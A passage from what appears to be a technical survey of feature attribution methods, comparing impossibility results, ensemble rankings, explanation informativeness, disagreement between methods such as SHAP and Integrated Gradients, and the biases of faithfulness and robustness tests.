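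*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) offers a better reason to expect an improvement. Its method scores a language model's internal components instead of its inputs. It learns an order of importance by repeatedly keeping a random number of top-ranked components, replacing the activity of the rest with activity from a different input, and adjusting the scores so that the model keeps its original behaviour. The paper gives two reasons why the theorem doesn't apply. The first is that only the order of the components matters, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing. This wouldn't help with A and B, since identical scores also produce identical orders. The second, more important reason is that the method optimises the task directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommended. On a benchmark that measures how well a model's behaviour survives when only its top-ranked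 components remain intact, the method scored 5.6, against 1.95 for the next-best entry. Because the method trains for almost exactly what the benchmark measures, the result supports choosing a method for a defined task but not using its scores for unrelated ones.

Researchers can also change the model instead of the attribution method. In *Sum-of-Parts*, You, Qu and colleagues (2025) build networks whose prediction is a weighted sum of parts, each computed from a group of features. They measure faithfulness by insertion error, the gap between the summed scores of the features inserted into an empty input and the resulting change in the target function. For certain polynomials with interacting features, they prove a lower bound on the total error of any model with one score per feature, and in their calculations the minimum error grew exponentially with the number of features. With one group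 for each term of the polynomial, the error can be zero. The explanation then scores groups, so it does not have to divide an interaction effect among individual features.

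## Limits that hold for every ranking or local explanation

The theorem on complete and linear methods does not apply to a method that lacks either completeness or linearity. Some other results apply regardless of which axioms a method satisfies, because they depend only on the kind of output: a ranking of the features, an explanation of one prediction, or one number per feature.

### Rankings when equally good models disagree

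Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, study rankings by global importance, such as a feature's average absolute SHAP value over a dataset. Retraining a model with a new random seed can reorder the features. Write $\varphi_j(f)$ for the importance of feature $j$ in model $f$. They want a ranking with three properties:

- Faithful: it puts $j$ above $k$ whenever $\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f)$.
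- Stable: it is the same for every model.
- Complete: it decides the order of every pair. (This has nothing to do with scores that sum to the output.)

The theorem assumes only the Rashomon property. This property means that for any two features in a correlated group, the first scores higher in one model in the class and the second scores higher in another.

The two-row data from earlier, $(0,0)$ and $(2,1)$, are enough for the proof. The models $7x_1$ and $14x_2$ both return the correct labels, 0 and 14. With marginal removal, the average absolute SHAP values are $(7,0)$ for the first model and $(0,7)$ for the second. A complete ranking must put one feature on top, and a stable ranking must put the same one on top for both models. The ranking is therefore unfaithful to $14x_2$ if that feature is $x_1$, and to $7x_1$ if it is $x_2$.

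Under this definition of faithfulness, a faithful ranking must put $x_1$ above $x_2$ for one model and below it for the other, so no stable ranking can be faithful to both, whether or not it is complete. Completeness matters only under a weaker definition, which forbids reversing a model's order but allows a tie. The remedy that Caraker and colleagues propose reports ties, so it relies on the weaker definition.

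They argue for the Rashomon property by symmetry. Suppose two features play interchangeable roles in the data, and the model class contains a copy of every model with those features swapped. Then for any model that relies more on $x_1$ than on $x_2$, there is an equally accurate model that relies more on $x_2$.

Two features can be highly correlated without their ranking being unstable. In data from the lender Lending Club, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age mattered about three times as much, and Caraker and colleagues found no unstable pair. Instability also depends on the removal rule. On the two-row data, conditional removal gives both features equal scores in every model, so no two models can disagree about their order. Caraker and colleagues state a version of the theorem for conditional SHAP values, but its proof requires a model that scores the two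 features differently. Their experiment on this point used a mode of the SHAP software that averages over background data, which is closer to marginal removal.

### Single models and ensembles

Caraker and colleagues sort methods into two families. They measure stability by the expected rank correlation between two independent runs, and unfaithfulness by how often a ranking reverses the order found in a randomly retrained model.

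| Family | Stability | Unfaithfulness for interchangeable features | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | stays below 1 | 1/2 | complete |
| Ensemble of $M$ models | approaches 1 as $M$ grows | 0 | has ties |

The 1/2 follows from symmetry. Half of the retrained models put $x_1$ first and half put $x_2$ first, so any fixed order is wrong for half of them.

The theorem's claim that no method lies outside these families has a simple counterexample. Averaging the scores of many models and breaking ties alphabetically gives a stable and complete ranking, but for each pair of interchangeable features it reverses the order found in half of the models. It remains true that no method can be perfectly stable, complete and free of reversals at once.

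Caraker and colleagues propose an ensemble method, DASH, which trains $M$ models with different seeds and averages each feature's importance. For the models $7x_1$ and $14x_2$, the average is $(3.5, 3.5)$, a tie. An exact tie requires a balanced ensemble, in which each feature of the group dominates equally often, and the recommended 25 models cannot be balanced between two features. Averaging alone does not settle the order of two interchangeable features, because their average difference is as likely to be positive as negative, however large $M$ is. A user therefore also needs a test. Caraker and colleagues divide the average difference between two features by its standard error, and call the order unreliable if the result is below 1.96.

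### What the Lean proofs cover

Caraker and colleagues checked 305 theorems and lemmas in Lean, a proof assistant. The proof of the ranking impossibility uses none of their own axioms and assumes only the Rashomon property, so the result holds for every model class with that property.

Other results depend on axioms about training. Many of them concern gradient-boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the ones before. Four axioms are enough to prove that the impossibility applies to these models. Nine imply that the dominant feature's importance is $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times that of a partner with correlation $\rho$. Proving that DASH converges requires all 16, as does proving a lower bound on the number of training runs needed to certify stability.

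Checking an earlier list of axioms in Lean also revealed two contradictions. One axiom was that every ensemble is balanced, which is false for an ensemble of identical models. Caraker and colleagues have since constructed an example that satisfies all 14 axioms about models and attributions, so those axioms are consistent.

Consistent axioms can still describe real training badly. At a correlation of 0.9, the formula gives a factor of 5.26, but the measured factor in models trained with XGBoost, a popular implementation of boosted trees, was between 1.30 and 2.49, depending on tree depth.

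### How well averaging works

In the Wisconsin breast cancer data, two measurements of cell nuclei, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", have a correlation of 0.98. Their order in the ranking had a flip rate of 48% across 50 retrained models, close to the maximum of 50%. Some of the instability came from changing the test data along with the seed. Of the 435 feature pairs, 162 were unstable when the split varied, compared with 102 when the data were fixed. Caraker and colleagues also surveyed 77 public datasets, and in 68% of them at least one correlated pair had a flip rate above 10%.

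On synthetic data with groups of five correlated features, DASH reduced the flip rate to about a fifth:

| Correlation | One model | DASH with 25 models | Confidence intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.0% | 3.8% | 0.2% |
| 0.7 | 16.4% | 3.1% | 0.8% |
| 0.9 | 18.7% | 3.7% | 3.1% |

The method in the last column does not rank features whose confidence intervals overlap, so it ranked only about 22 of 40 pairs. In a separate synthetic experiment, using 25 models brought the flip rate below 1%.

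Convergence was much slower for the two breast cancer measurements. The flip rate was 45% for single models and for ensembles of 10, 30% for ensembles of 25, and zero for ensembles of 50. The zero is probably an artefact, because only 50 models existed, so every ensemble of 50 drawn without repetition is the same one. By the paper's formula, about 14% of independent ensembles of that size would get the order wrong, and reducing this to 5% would take about 120 models per ensemble.

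### What an explanation adds to the prediction

Günther and colleagues define an informative explanation relative to a class $\mathcal F$ of models that the user considers possible. After seeing the prediction at $x_0$, and then the explanation $E(f,x_0)$, the user can narrow the class down to

$$\mathcal F_{\text{predict}} = \{g\in\mathcal F : g(x_0)=f(x_0)\},\qquad \mathcal F_{\text{explain}} = \{g\in\mathcal F_{\text{predict}} : E(g,x_0)=E(f,x_0)\}$$

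The explanation is informative if, with positive probability over a finite random sample of other inputs, the models in $\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}$ can produce fewer patterns of outputs on the sample than the models in $\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}$.

Suppose a user knows that $f$ is a straight line and that $f(2)=5$. The output at 3 could be anything. If the user then learns that the slope is 1, the output at 3 must be 6, so the gradient is informative. But if $f$ may also have smooth wiggles up to 0.01 high, the slope at 2 could come from a wiggle, and the output at 3 could again be anything.

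This standard is stricter than faithfulness. An explanation that merely repeats the prediction is perfectly faithful, but it rules out nothing new.

The framework covers explanations that aren't feature attributions, such as anchors and counterfactuals. An anchor is a rule that the input satisfies, such as "income above \$40,000", together with the share of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same label as the original input. A counterfactual is another input with a different label.

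| Explanation | Uninformative if the user knows only that $f$ is | Informative with |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | differentiable, even with a limit on its slope | limits on the slope and on how fast the gradient changes |
| SHAP, marginal removal | a decision tree | a limit on the tree's depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | a decision tree | a limit on the tree's depth |
| Counterfactual | continuous, differentiable or a decision tree | a limit on depth, or a limit on slope plus the counterfactual's score |

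The negative results are all proved by taking any model that fits the prediction and altering it where the sample has no points until it has the required explanation. For the gradient, it is enough to alter the model in a tiny ball around $x_0$.

SHAP values depend on more of the input space, but with marginal removal they still depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with $x_0$. For an input of $(2,1)$, the point $(1.7, 0.4)$ shares neither value. A deep tree can have a very small leaf around that point with any output, and the SHAP values stay the same if changes at other points that share neither value keep the average constant.

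Any finite number of such explanations is equally uninformative, because the model can satisfy each one through changes that miss the sample. (The result of Bhattacharjee and colleagues on discarding features does not conflict with this, since it uses the scores at every combination of feature values.)

Some explanations are informative even for very complex models because they guarantee the label across a whole region. An anchor without exceptions guarantees one label throughout a box, and the nearest possible counterfactual guarantees that every input closer to $x_0$ has the same label as $x_0$. In practice, search software returns a nearby counterfactual without proving that it is the nearest. A limit on the model's slope can still guarantee the label in a region around that counterfactual. If the counterfactual has a score of $-0.3$ and the slope never exceeds 2, every input less than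 0.15 from it also has a negative score.

The definition sets a low bar, since an explanation counts as informative if it rules out some behaviour in a tiny neighbourhood. But an explanation that made most alternatives very unlikely would still count as uninformative if it strictly excluded none. A user with good reason to expect a smooth model may therefore learn more than the negative results suggest. Günther and colleagues leave a probabilistic version of the definition for future work.

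### What one number per feature cannot represent

The limits proved by You and colleagues hold even if the user knows the function completely. Besides insertion error, they define deletion error, the gap between the summed scores of a set of features and the drop in output when those features are set to zero. They add up the errors over all sets of features.

Take $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$. The output drops by 1 whether a user deletes $x_1$, $x_2$ or both, so the total error is

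$$|1-\phi_1|+|1-\phi_2|+|1-\phi_1-\phi_2| \ge 1$$

No scores can do better than 1. The occlusion scores $(1,1)$ and the Shapley values $(0.5,0.5)$ both reach it.

You and colleagues inferred exponential growth from a curve fitted to results for up to 20 features, and left it as a conjecture. For the deletion error of a single product, a direct proof is possible. Relabelling the features does not change the total error, and averaging the scores over all relabellings cannot raise it, so some set of equal scores is optimal. When $d$ is even, a score of $2/d$ for each feature minimises the total error, which is then

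$$\binom{d}{d/2}-1$$

This equals 1 for two features, 251 for ten and 184,755 for twenty. But the number of sets doubles with each added feature, so the average error per set is about 0.25 for ten features and 0.18 for twenty, and approaches zero as $d$ grows.

Insertion error behaves differently, because giving every feature in a single product a score of zero produces an error only when all the features are present. You et al. therefore use two overlapping products, of which the smallest example is $x_1x_2+x_2x_3$. When every feature equals 1, the scores $(0,1,0)$ achieve the minimum total error of 2. They give $x_1$ and $x_3$ no credit, although removing either one halves the output. The Shapley values, $(0.5,1,0.5)$, credit all three features but have a total error of 4, so a low insertion error is a poor reason to prefer one set of scores.

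The theorems in You et al. limit the scores and not the predictions, so they don't support the paper's conclusion that models with one term per feature cannot model high-dimensional data. In the paper's definition, each feature's coefficient may depend on the whole input, so such a model can predict $x_1x_2$ perfectly. You et al. also describe the features as correlated, but the theorems concern features that the function multiplies together and assume nothing about how the data are distributed.

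You and colleagues prove that scoring groups of features removes the error for polynomials. In the model $3x_1+2x_1^2x_2$ at $(2,1)$, the group $\{x_1\}$ gets a score of 6 and the group $\{x_1,x_2\}$ gets 8. A group counts as inserted once all its members are present, and as deleted once any member is gone. Inserting $x_1$ alone therefore adds 6 and deleting $x_2$ removes 8, as in the model. These scores are the Harsanyi dividends, which exist for every function, so groups can always achieve zero error. However, a function of $d$ features may need up to $2^d-1$ groups.

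The Sum-of-Parts network learns up to 20 groups, each containing a fifth of an image's patches, and runs an existing classifier on each group separately. On ImageNet-S, its error rate was 26.7%, compared with 30.6% for the best alternative and 9.7% for the original classifier. The alternative used SHAP to choose a single group, so part of Sum-of-Parts' advantage may come from having more groups. The group scores add up exactly to the Sum-of-Parts network's output, but they explain that network and not the more accurate original classifier.

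### Which limits apply to one fixed model

| Result | What varies | Condition | Ways around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking impossibility | the trained model | models order two features differently | keep one model, or allow ties |
| Uninformative explanations | the models that a user considers possible | the class of models is very flexible | know limits on the model, or query it |
| Sum-of-Parts bounds | the set of features present | features interact | score groups |

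The ranking impossibility does not restrict a user with one fixed model, who can sort its scores. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge this and say that instability arises in retraining, audits and comparisons between models. In their simulation of a lender with 25 equally plausible models, 43% of 6,602 rejected applicants would get a different main reason depending on the model. However, each reason may be correct for its own model. If the lender's model is $7x_1$, the main reason is $x_1$, and the tie from DASH would credit a feature that the model ignores.

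The same objection applies to Caraker and colleagues' claim that using SHAP to audit a model for proxy discrimination amounts to a coin flip. If retraining makes a model rely on a proxy for a protected attribute, the audit result should change. For debugging a deployed model, they themselves recommend reporting that model's SHAP values alongside the DASH average, with a warning about instability.

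The informativeness results apply to a fixed model if the user sees only predictions and explanations, as a rejected applicant usually does. A developer can instead run the model on other inputs. The Sum-of-Parts limit holds even for someone who can run the model or knows its formula. That limit is also why no scores for the small model satisfy both sensitivity-1 and sensitivity-2. For $7x_1$, which has no interaction effect, the scores $(14,0)$ satisfy both.

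## Do methods in one family behave alike in tests?

Methods that share a formula or a set of axioms should behave alike on trained models, at least where the theorems about their family apply. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) collected the best-known data for checking this in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They first interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen two methods disagree about the same prediction. All but one considered the raw scores of different methods not directly comparable. Instead, they compared which features ranked highest, in what order and with which signs.

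### Six methods on four datasets

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures of agreement. Four of them look at the top $k$ features of two explanations:

- Feature agreement is the share of top features that both explanations list.
- Rank agreement counts only those that also have the same position.
- Sign agreement counts only those with the same sign.
- Signed rank agreement requires both.

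The other two cover any chosen set of features. One is the ordinary rank correlation, and the other is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

None of the six measures depends on the size of the scores. On the small model $3x_1+2x_1^2x_2$ at $(2,1)$, all seven methods from the opening comparison would agree perfectly on every measure, even though the ratio between the two scores ranges from 1.3 to 4.25 across the methods.

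| Data | Features | Models |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (4,937 criminal defendants) | 7 | logistic regression, neural network, two tree ensembles |
| German Credit (1,000 loan applicants) | 20 | the same four |
| AG News (news articles) | words | LSTM |
| PASCAL VOC 2012 (photographs) | pixels or image segments | ResNet-18 |

One study compared LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients. On its two tabular datasets, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients. For every model with a gradient, both methods in the first pair disagreed strongly with both methods in the second.

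The usual division into gradient-based and perturbation-based methods is a poor guide here, since all four methods use gradients. Methods tend to agree when they all report slopes or all report contributions. Han and colleagues found the same two clusters on their health and credit data. The split appears even for logistic regression, so it doesn't require a complicated model or a faulty explanation. In the earlier example of $3x_1+2x_2$ at $(1,4)$, the slopes $(3,2)$ and the contributions $(3,8)$ have a rank correlation of $-1$.

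This prediction failed on news articles. The four gradient-based methods correlated well with one another, and Integrated Gradients was closer to the other three than to LIME or KernelSHAP. The gradient and gradient × input shared 61% of their top 11 words.

LIME and KernelSHAP fit the same kind of regression with different weights, so their results should be similar. Their rank correlation was 0.90 on image segments, but on text, KernelSHAP's rank correlation with the other methods was only about 0.2 to 0.4. Sampling error may have contributed, because Krishna and colleagues used 500 masks for texts that averaged about 44 words, though they report that more samples barely changed the scores. For individual pixels, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had almost no rank correlation (0.001).

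In a separate survey, 14 practitioners said they had encountered such disagreements in their work. Half resolved them with personal rules of thumb, such as relying on a favourite method, and about a third had no way to resolve them.

### How much of the disagreement comes from baselines

Krishna and colleagues compared features within one prediction, while Koenen and Wright, in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, followed each feature across many predictions. They simulated data in which the outcome is the sum of each feature's separate effect, plus noise, so they knew the true effect of every feature in every case. They then trained 200 networks on 12 features and correlated each feature's scores with its true effects over 1,000 test cases.

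With standardised features, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and two methods that approximate Shapley values all tracked the true effects closely. Gradient × input did well on linear effects and worse on nonlinear ones. For continuous features, the gradient and SmoothGrad had correlations with the true effects of around zero, as expected, because both measure slopes.

Koenen and Wright conclude that differing baselines cause most of the disagreement. For example, suppose $f=x_1+x_2$, where $x_1$ averages 0 and $x_2$ averages 2. At $(1, 2.5)$, a baseline of zero gives scores of $(1, 2.5)$ and ranks $x_2$ first, while a baseline at the averages gives $(1, 0.5)$ and ranks $x_1$ first. But changing the baseline subtracts the same constant from a feature's score for every input, so the correlation across inputs between that feature's scores and its true effects stays the same.

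This confirms the prediction that methods with both completeness and linearity must agree on an additive model. Once the baseline is fixed, those two properties allow only one possible score per feature. The simulations suggest that networks trained on additive data are nearly additive. The simulated features did not interact or correlate, so the results don't show how the methods behave when they do.

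In a second simulation, the task was to find the 10 of 20 features that mattered. The gradient was nearly perfect for linear and categorical effects, while methods with a single baseline did noticeably worse. An important feature in a linear model has a nonzero slope everywhere, but its contribution is near zero when its value is close to the baseline. A method that fails one reasonable test can therefore be the best on another.

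*GRANITE* (2026) covers the cases that these simulations left out. It traces disagreement to how methods handle interactions and correlated features. These correspond to the summary rule and the removal rule, respectively, so the removal-based framework includes the right causes.

The amount of disagreement also depends on the network. In *Position* (2026), the stability of explanations varied by 1.3% between attribution methods for the image classifier DenseNet201, but degraded by 17.3% for InceptionV3. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanation methods a training objective. Agreement produced this way is weak evidence of faithfulness, because it may only mean that the network has become closer to additive, and many methods coincide on additive networks.

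### What the tests reward

When methods disagree, the obvious next step is to test which one is more faithful. The deletion test removes features in order of their scores and tracks how fast the prediction falls, and the insertion test adds them back to an empty input. A related test, which Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, use under the name of fidelity, takes many sets $S$ of $k$ features and computes the correlation between

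$$\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad f(x)-f(x \text{ with } S \text{ at the baseline})$$

If each set holds a single feature, the drops on the right are the occlusion scores by definition, so occlusion with the same baseline gets a correlation of 1. For larger sets, the scores with the highest possible correlation are the coefficients of a least-squares regression of the drops on the features removed. This is LIME's regression with all its weight on masks that remove $k$ features. Whatever $k$ the tester picks, no method can correlate better than a removal-based one built for that $k$ and baseline. This is the general reason each method did best in the digit experiments of Covert and colleagues when the test hid pixels the way the method did.

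Infidelity similarly favours LIME. Chen, Subhash and colleagues (2022) point out in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* that LIME chooses its weights to minimise the same kind of error that infidelity measures. Another method, GreedyAS, directly optimises robustness-$S_r$, a test that measures the smallest change to a chosen set of features that flips the prediction. Kiourti and colleagues object that using this test to compare GreedyAS with other methods is biased.

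Deletion and insertion also ignore the size of the scores. *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two methods that score three features $(1, 2, 3)$ and $(1, 1.1, 100)$. Both methods rank the features in the same order, so they get the same result, although they assign very different importance to the third feature.

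A test called ROAR is meant to avoid deletion's other weakness, its unrealistic inputs, by removing the top-scoring pixels from every image and training a new network on what is left. A large fall in accuracy is taken as evidence for the method. Li and colleagues showed how this can go wrong with small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. They altered 70% of the pixels in two ways, both of which erased the centre of each picture. One version also altered a small region near the edge, whose position depended on the class. The network retrained on that version reached an accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.66 for the other, because it had learned to identify the class from the shape of the altered area.

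Retraining has a more basic problem as a test of faithfulness to one model. On the two-row data, a correct attribution for the model $7x_1$ gives all the credit to $x_1$. But a model retrained without $x_1$ can still predict the labels perfectly from $x_2$, so the correct attribution fails the test. ROAR measures what information the data contain, much as conditional removal does.

Planting known features in the data doesn't remove these preferences either. Li and colleagues added watermarks that encode the class to two copies of a dataset, using square patches in one and stripes in the other. They then designed two attribution methods, one to exploit each shape. Each method ranked first on the dataset it was designed for and did poorly on the other. On the original photographs, the method designed for squares ranked last of the four they tested.

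Robustness tests usually report maximum sensitivity, the largest change in the scores within a distance $r$ of the input:

$$\max_{\|\tilde x-x\|\le r}\ \|\phi(f,\tilde x)-\phi(f,x)\|$$

Dividing each change by $\|\tilde x-x\|$ gives a local version of the Lipschitz constant. Chen and colleagues note that a limit on this ratio rules out the sudden jumps that a limit on maximum sensitivity still allows.

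Both versions favour methods with small scores. In the small model, moving $x_1$ from 2 to 2.1 changes the gradient by 9.1 times as much as the input, and gradient × input by 21.1 times as much. As a share of the score vector's length, the changes are 6.7% and 9.0%, so much of the apparent difference comes from scale.

### Soundness and coverage

Li and colleagues propose two tests that account for the size of the scores and require no retraining or planted features. Suppose we knew which features carry information that the model uses. Soundness is the share of the total score that falls on those features. The second measure is the share of the useful information that lies in features with a positive score. Li and colleagues call it completeness, but coverage is a clearer name because completeness also refers to the unrelated property that scores sum to the output.

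Since nobody knows which features are useful, the soundness test uses accuracy to identify them. It starts with empty inputs and adds features in descending order of score. If a step raises the network's accuracy by less than a small threshold, the test marks that step's features as uninformative. It stops once accuracy reaches a chosen level. If three steps add features with total scores of 5, 3 and 2, and only the second step's gain in accuracy is below the threshold, soundness is $7/10$.

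This does distinguish $(1,2,3)$ from $(1,1.1,100)$. But the network still has to run on incomplete inputs, so the test needs a removal rule and keeps the preference that comes with it. Also, if two features help only in combination, adding the first one doesn't raise accuracy, which counts against the method even though the model uses that feature. Adding a duplicate of a feature already present causes the same problem. The definitions also assume that scores are never negative, so the test can't check signs.

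### Curved paths and better baselines

All path methods satisfy completeness, but they can use different baselines and paths. Several recent methods change both at once, using a generative model that turns random noise into a picture step by step. The noise serves as the baseline, and the steps form a curved path. Kavak and Wachinger separated the two changes in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (November 2026).

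Kavak and Wachinger's theory builds on the completeness proof. If both ends of the path are fixed, changing the path can only move credit between features, and on an additive model it can't move any. Changing the baseline changes the total that the scores must add up to. They also prove that if the generator follows an exactly optimal transport path, with squared distance as the cost function, the path is still a straight line.

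The study compared 15 methods using nine measures on three image datasets and two classifiers. The table gives averages for some of the methods. "Class similarity" compares the map for the correct class with the map for a random one, so a value near 1 means the map barely depends on the class.

| Method | Baseline | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Class similarity (lower is better) |
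|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | black | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.61 |
| Guided IG (adaptive path) | black | 0.227 | 0.261 | 0.61 |
| Expected Gradients | training images | 0.174 | 0.372 | 0.48 |
| Curved path, diffusion model | matched noise | 0.156 | 0.320 | 0.61 |
| Curved path, flow model | matched noise | 0.136 | 0.335 | 0.58 |
| Straight path | one random noise image | 0.127 | 0.347 | 0.53 |
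| Straight paths | 16 random noise images | 0.090 | 0.458 | 0.40 |
| Guided Backpropagation (one classifier) | none | 0.171 | 0.154 | 0.98 |

Kavak and Wachinger then tested each choice separately in controlled comparisons. For each generator, they straightened the curved paths while keeping both endpoints, and counted significant differences across 48 combinations of dataset, classifier and measure. Straightening helped in 33 combinations and hurt in 3 with the diffusion model, but helped in 10 and hurt in 13 with the flow model, so curvature had no consistent benefit. Giving each image another image's noise helped in 33 of 96 comparisons and hurt in 7. Averaging over 16 noise baselines beat averaging over 16 differently bent paths from one baseline in 40 of 48 comparisons.

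The results agree with the theory about which choice should matter more. They also show that shared axioms are a poor guide to performance on these tests, since deletion scores for path methods ranged from 0.090 to 0.264. The path still matters, though. Averaging 16 bent paths from one noise image gave a deletion score of 0.099, better than the 0.127 for a single straight path.

Part of the advantage of noise over black may come from how the tests hide pixels. They use the average colour of the training images, and the random noise also averages out to a mid-grey. This can't be the whole explanation, because the class similarity measure hides no pixels and still improved from 0.61 to 0.40.

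Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients agreed closely on tabular data, but on images they scored 0.199 and 0.264 on deletion. The pixel values ran from $-1$ for black to 1 for white, so gradient × input had an implicit baseline of grey, while Integrated Gradients used black. Two methods that give similar results under a shared baseline can give different results when their baselines differ.

The result for Guided Backpropagation confirms another prediction. Sixt and colleagues had found that its maps barely depend on the layers that separate the classes, and its class similarity here was 0.98. Yet it would rank above Integrated Gradients in a test that only checks whether the highest-scoring pixel falls on the object, which happened in 84% of images for Guided Backpropagation and 71% for Integrated Gradients.

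Kavak and Wachinger also criticise a rival method, DiffIG, for steering its paths with a model trained on the same deletion and insertion measure used to evaluate DiffIG. Without this steering, DiffIG still achieved 96% to 99% of its best result, so most of the benefit came from averaging over many paths.

### Methods that agree with each other and not with interventions

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested agreement on the internal features of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. In October 2026, they applied a sparse autoencoder to the model as it read film reviews. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Theirs had 32,768 features, on which they trained two small classifiers, called probes, to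 tell positive reviews from negative ones.

SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient × activation (measured from a baseline) all give feature $j$ the score $w_j(x_j-b_j)$ on the linear probe. The computed scores differed by about five parts in a million. The probe is another example of the additive case, so Xie and Al-Moubayed rightly treat this agreement as a check on their code.

The other probe was a small ReLU network on 116 of the features. Its rank correlations, based on the absolute size of the scores, were:

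| Pair | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients and gradient × activation | 0.80 |
| Integrated Gradients and SHAP | 0.62 |
| SHAP and gradient × activation | 0.42 |
| Size of the probe's weights and any of the three | at most 0.04 |

Methods that give identical attributions on a linear model gave different ones on a network with one hidden layer, though these attributions were still much closer to each other than to the weights.

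The researchers then increased each feature's activity inside GPT-2 and measured how this changed the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful". For the ReLU probe, SHAP and Integrated Gradients both had a rank correlation of about 0.28 with the size of the change, but neither predicted its direction. For the linear probe, the plain weights predicted the direction best, with a correlation of 0.41, while the three attribution methods had a correlation of $-0.05$.

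Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods is not evidence of faithfulness. They are right, and the identical scores on the linear probe illustrate this well, but the low correlations could have other causes. One is that the experiment measures GPT-2 rather than the probe that the scores explain. Another is that the experiment raises a feature's activity, which tests slopes and so favours the weights over contributions, as the recourse experiments of Bilodeau and colleagues did.

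They also edited reviews so that they knew what caused the change. When they added a phrase with a sentiment word, SHAP scored 0.79 at identifying the affected features, where guessing gives 0.5. When they deleted the only sentiment word, SHAP scored 0.52. They suspect that a deletion causes changes in many features, each too small to detect.

### Does a low robustness score blame the right thing?

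The usual robustness tests compare the attribution scores of two nearby inputs. In December 2025, Kiourti and colleagues argued that these tests count the network's own instability against the attribution method. A network can give very different outputs for two images that look the same to a person, and a faithful explanation ought to change when that happens. In one of their examples, adding random noise of at most 0.05 to each pixel made the network misclassify about half of the noisy copies.

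If the output changes by $\Delta$, the sum of a complete method's scores must also change by $\Delta$, so the score vector must move a Euclidean distance of at least $|\Delta|/\sqrt d$. In the small model, moving $x_1$ from 2 to 2.1 raises the output by 1.12, so the scores of any complete method must move by at least 0.79. The Shapley values move by 0.82, so nearly all of their apparent instability is unavoidable for a complete method.

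Kiourti and colleagues therefore call two inputs similar only if they are close and the network also gives them similar outputs:

$$|f(x)-f(\tilde x)|\le\delta \quad\text{and}\quad \|x-\tilde x\|\le\rho$$

Their measure, output similarity-based robustness, is the average distance between $\phi(f,x)$ and $\phi(f,\tilde x)$ over such inputs. In the small model, $(2.1, 0.873)$ has the same output as $(2,1)$, and its Shapley values are $(10.15, 3.85)$. The Shapley values change 1.3 times as much as the input does, compared with 8.2 times when only $x_1$ changes.

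To find similar images, they trained a separate generator for each input, with $\delta=5$. They tested the new measure on handwritten digits, small photographs and chest X-rays, with one well-trained and one badly trained network for each. On the photographs, the two networks were 83.9% and 56.9% accurate. Ordinary sensitivity ranked Integrated Gradients last for the well-trained photograph network and fourth for the badly trained one. The new measure ranked the methods in the same order for both networks on every dataset.

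A stable order is encouraging but doesn't prove that the measure isolates the method's effect. The measure compares unscaled scores, so the order could partly reflect how large each method's scores usually are. Matching the outputs also doesn't remove the network's influence, because it doesn't control for the curvature that Dombrowski and colleagues exploited or the model's Lipschitz constant $L$ in Lin and colleagues' bound.

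SmoothGrad was the second most robust method and had the lowest fidelity. Both results fit the theory that smoothing makes attributions more stable but less accurate about the original model. However, SmoothGrad's fidelity score is also lower because the test removes features, while SmoothGrad measures slopes.

These studies leave some family predictions about robustness untested. Based on their spectral norms, the Banzhaf value should resist errors in the model's outputs better than the Shapley value, which should resist them better than occlusion. Kiourti and colleagues included none of these three methods. Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements to five choices: the value function, the baseline, the path, the distribution of altered inputs, and the rule for passing credit through a network. A fair test of the predicted ranking would hold all of these fixed, including the removal rule,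 and vary only the summary rule, as Kavak and Wachinger did for baselines and paths.

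## How the groupings overlap, and what shared proofs gain and lose

Most attribution methods belong to several groupings, so more than one theorem applies to their scores. In the table below, "yes" means the paper that proposed the grouping lists the method as a member. "Fits" means the paper does not list the method, but some setting of its formula produces it.

| Method | Removal | Modified gradient × input | Local approximation | Taylor terms | Complete and linear |
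|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Gradient × input | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| LRP-ε | no | yes | fits on ReLU networks | yes, on ReLU networks | no |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | no | yes | no | yes, layer by layer | no |
| Integrated Gradients | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Occlusion | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| LIME | yes | no | yes | fits without a penalty | no |
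| Banzhaf value | yes | no | fits | fits | no |
| Shapley value, baseline removal | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Shapley value, conditional removal | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Guided Backpropagation | no | no | no | no | no |

The Shapley value has two rows because switching from baseline to conditional removal excludes it from three groupings. Guided Backpropagation belongs to none of the five groupings, and only the results on propagation rules cover it.

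Deng and colleagues compare frameworks by the number of methods each covers, counting fourteen for their own, six for Lundberg and Lee's and five for Ancona and colleagues'. They leave out the 26 that Covert and colleagues describe. These counts depend partly on which methods the researchers chose to list. For example, the Banzhaf value fits the Taylor formula but is not among the fourteen.

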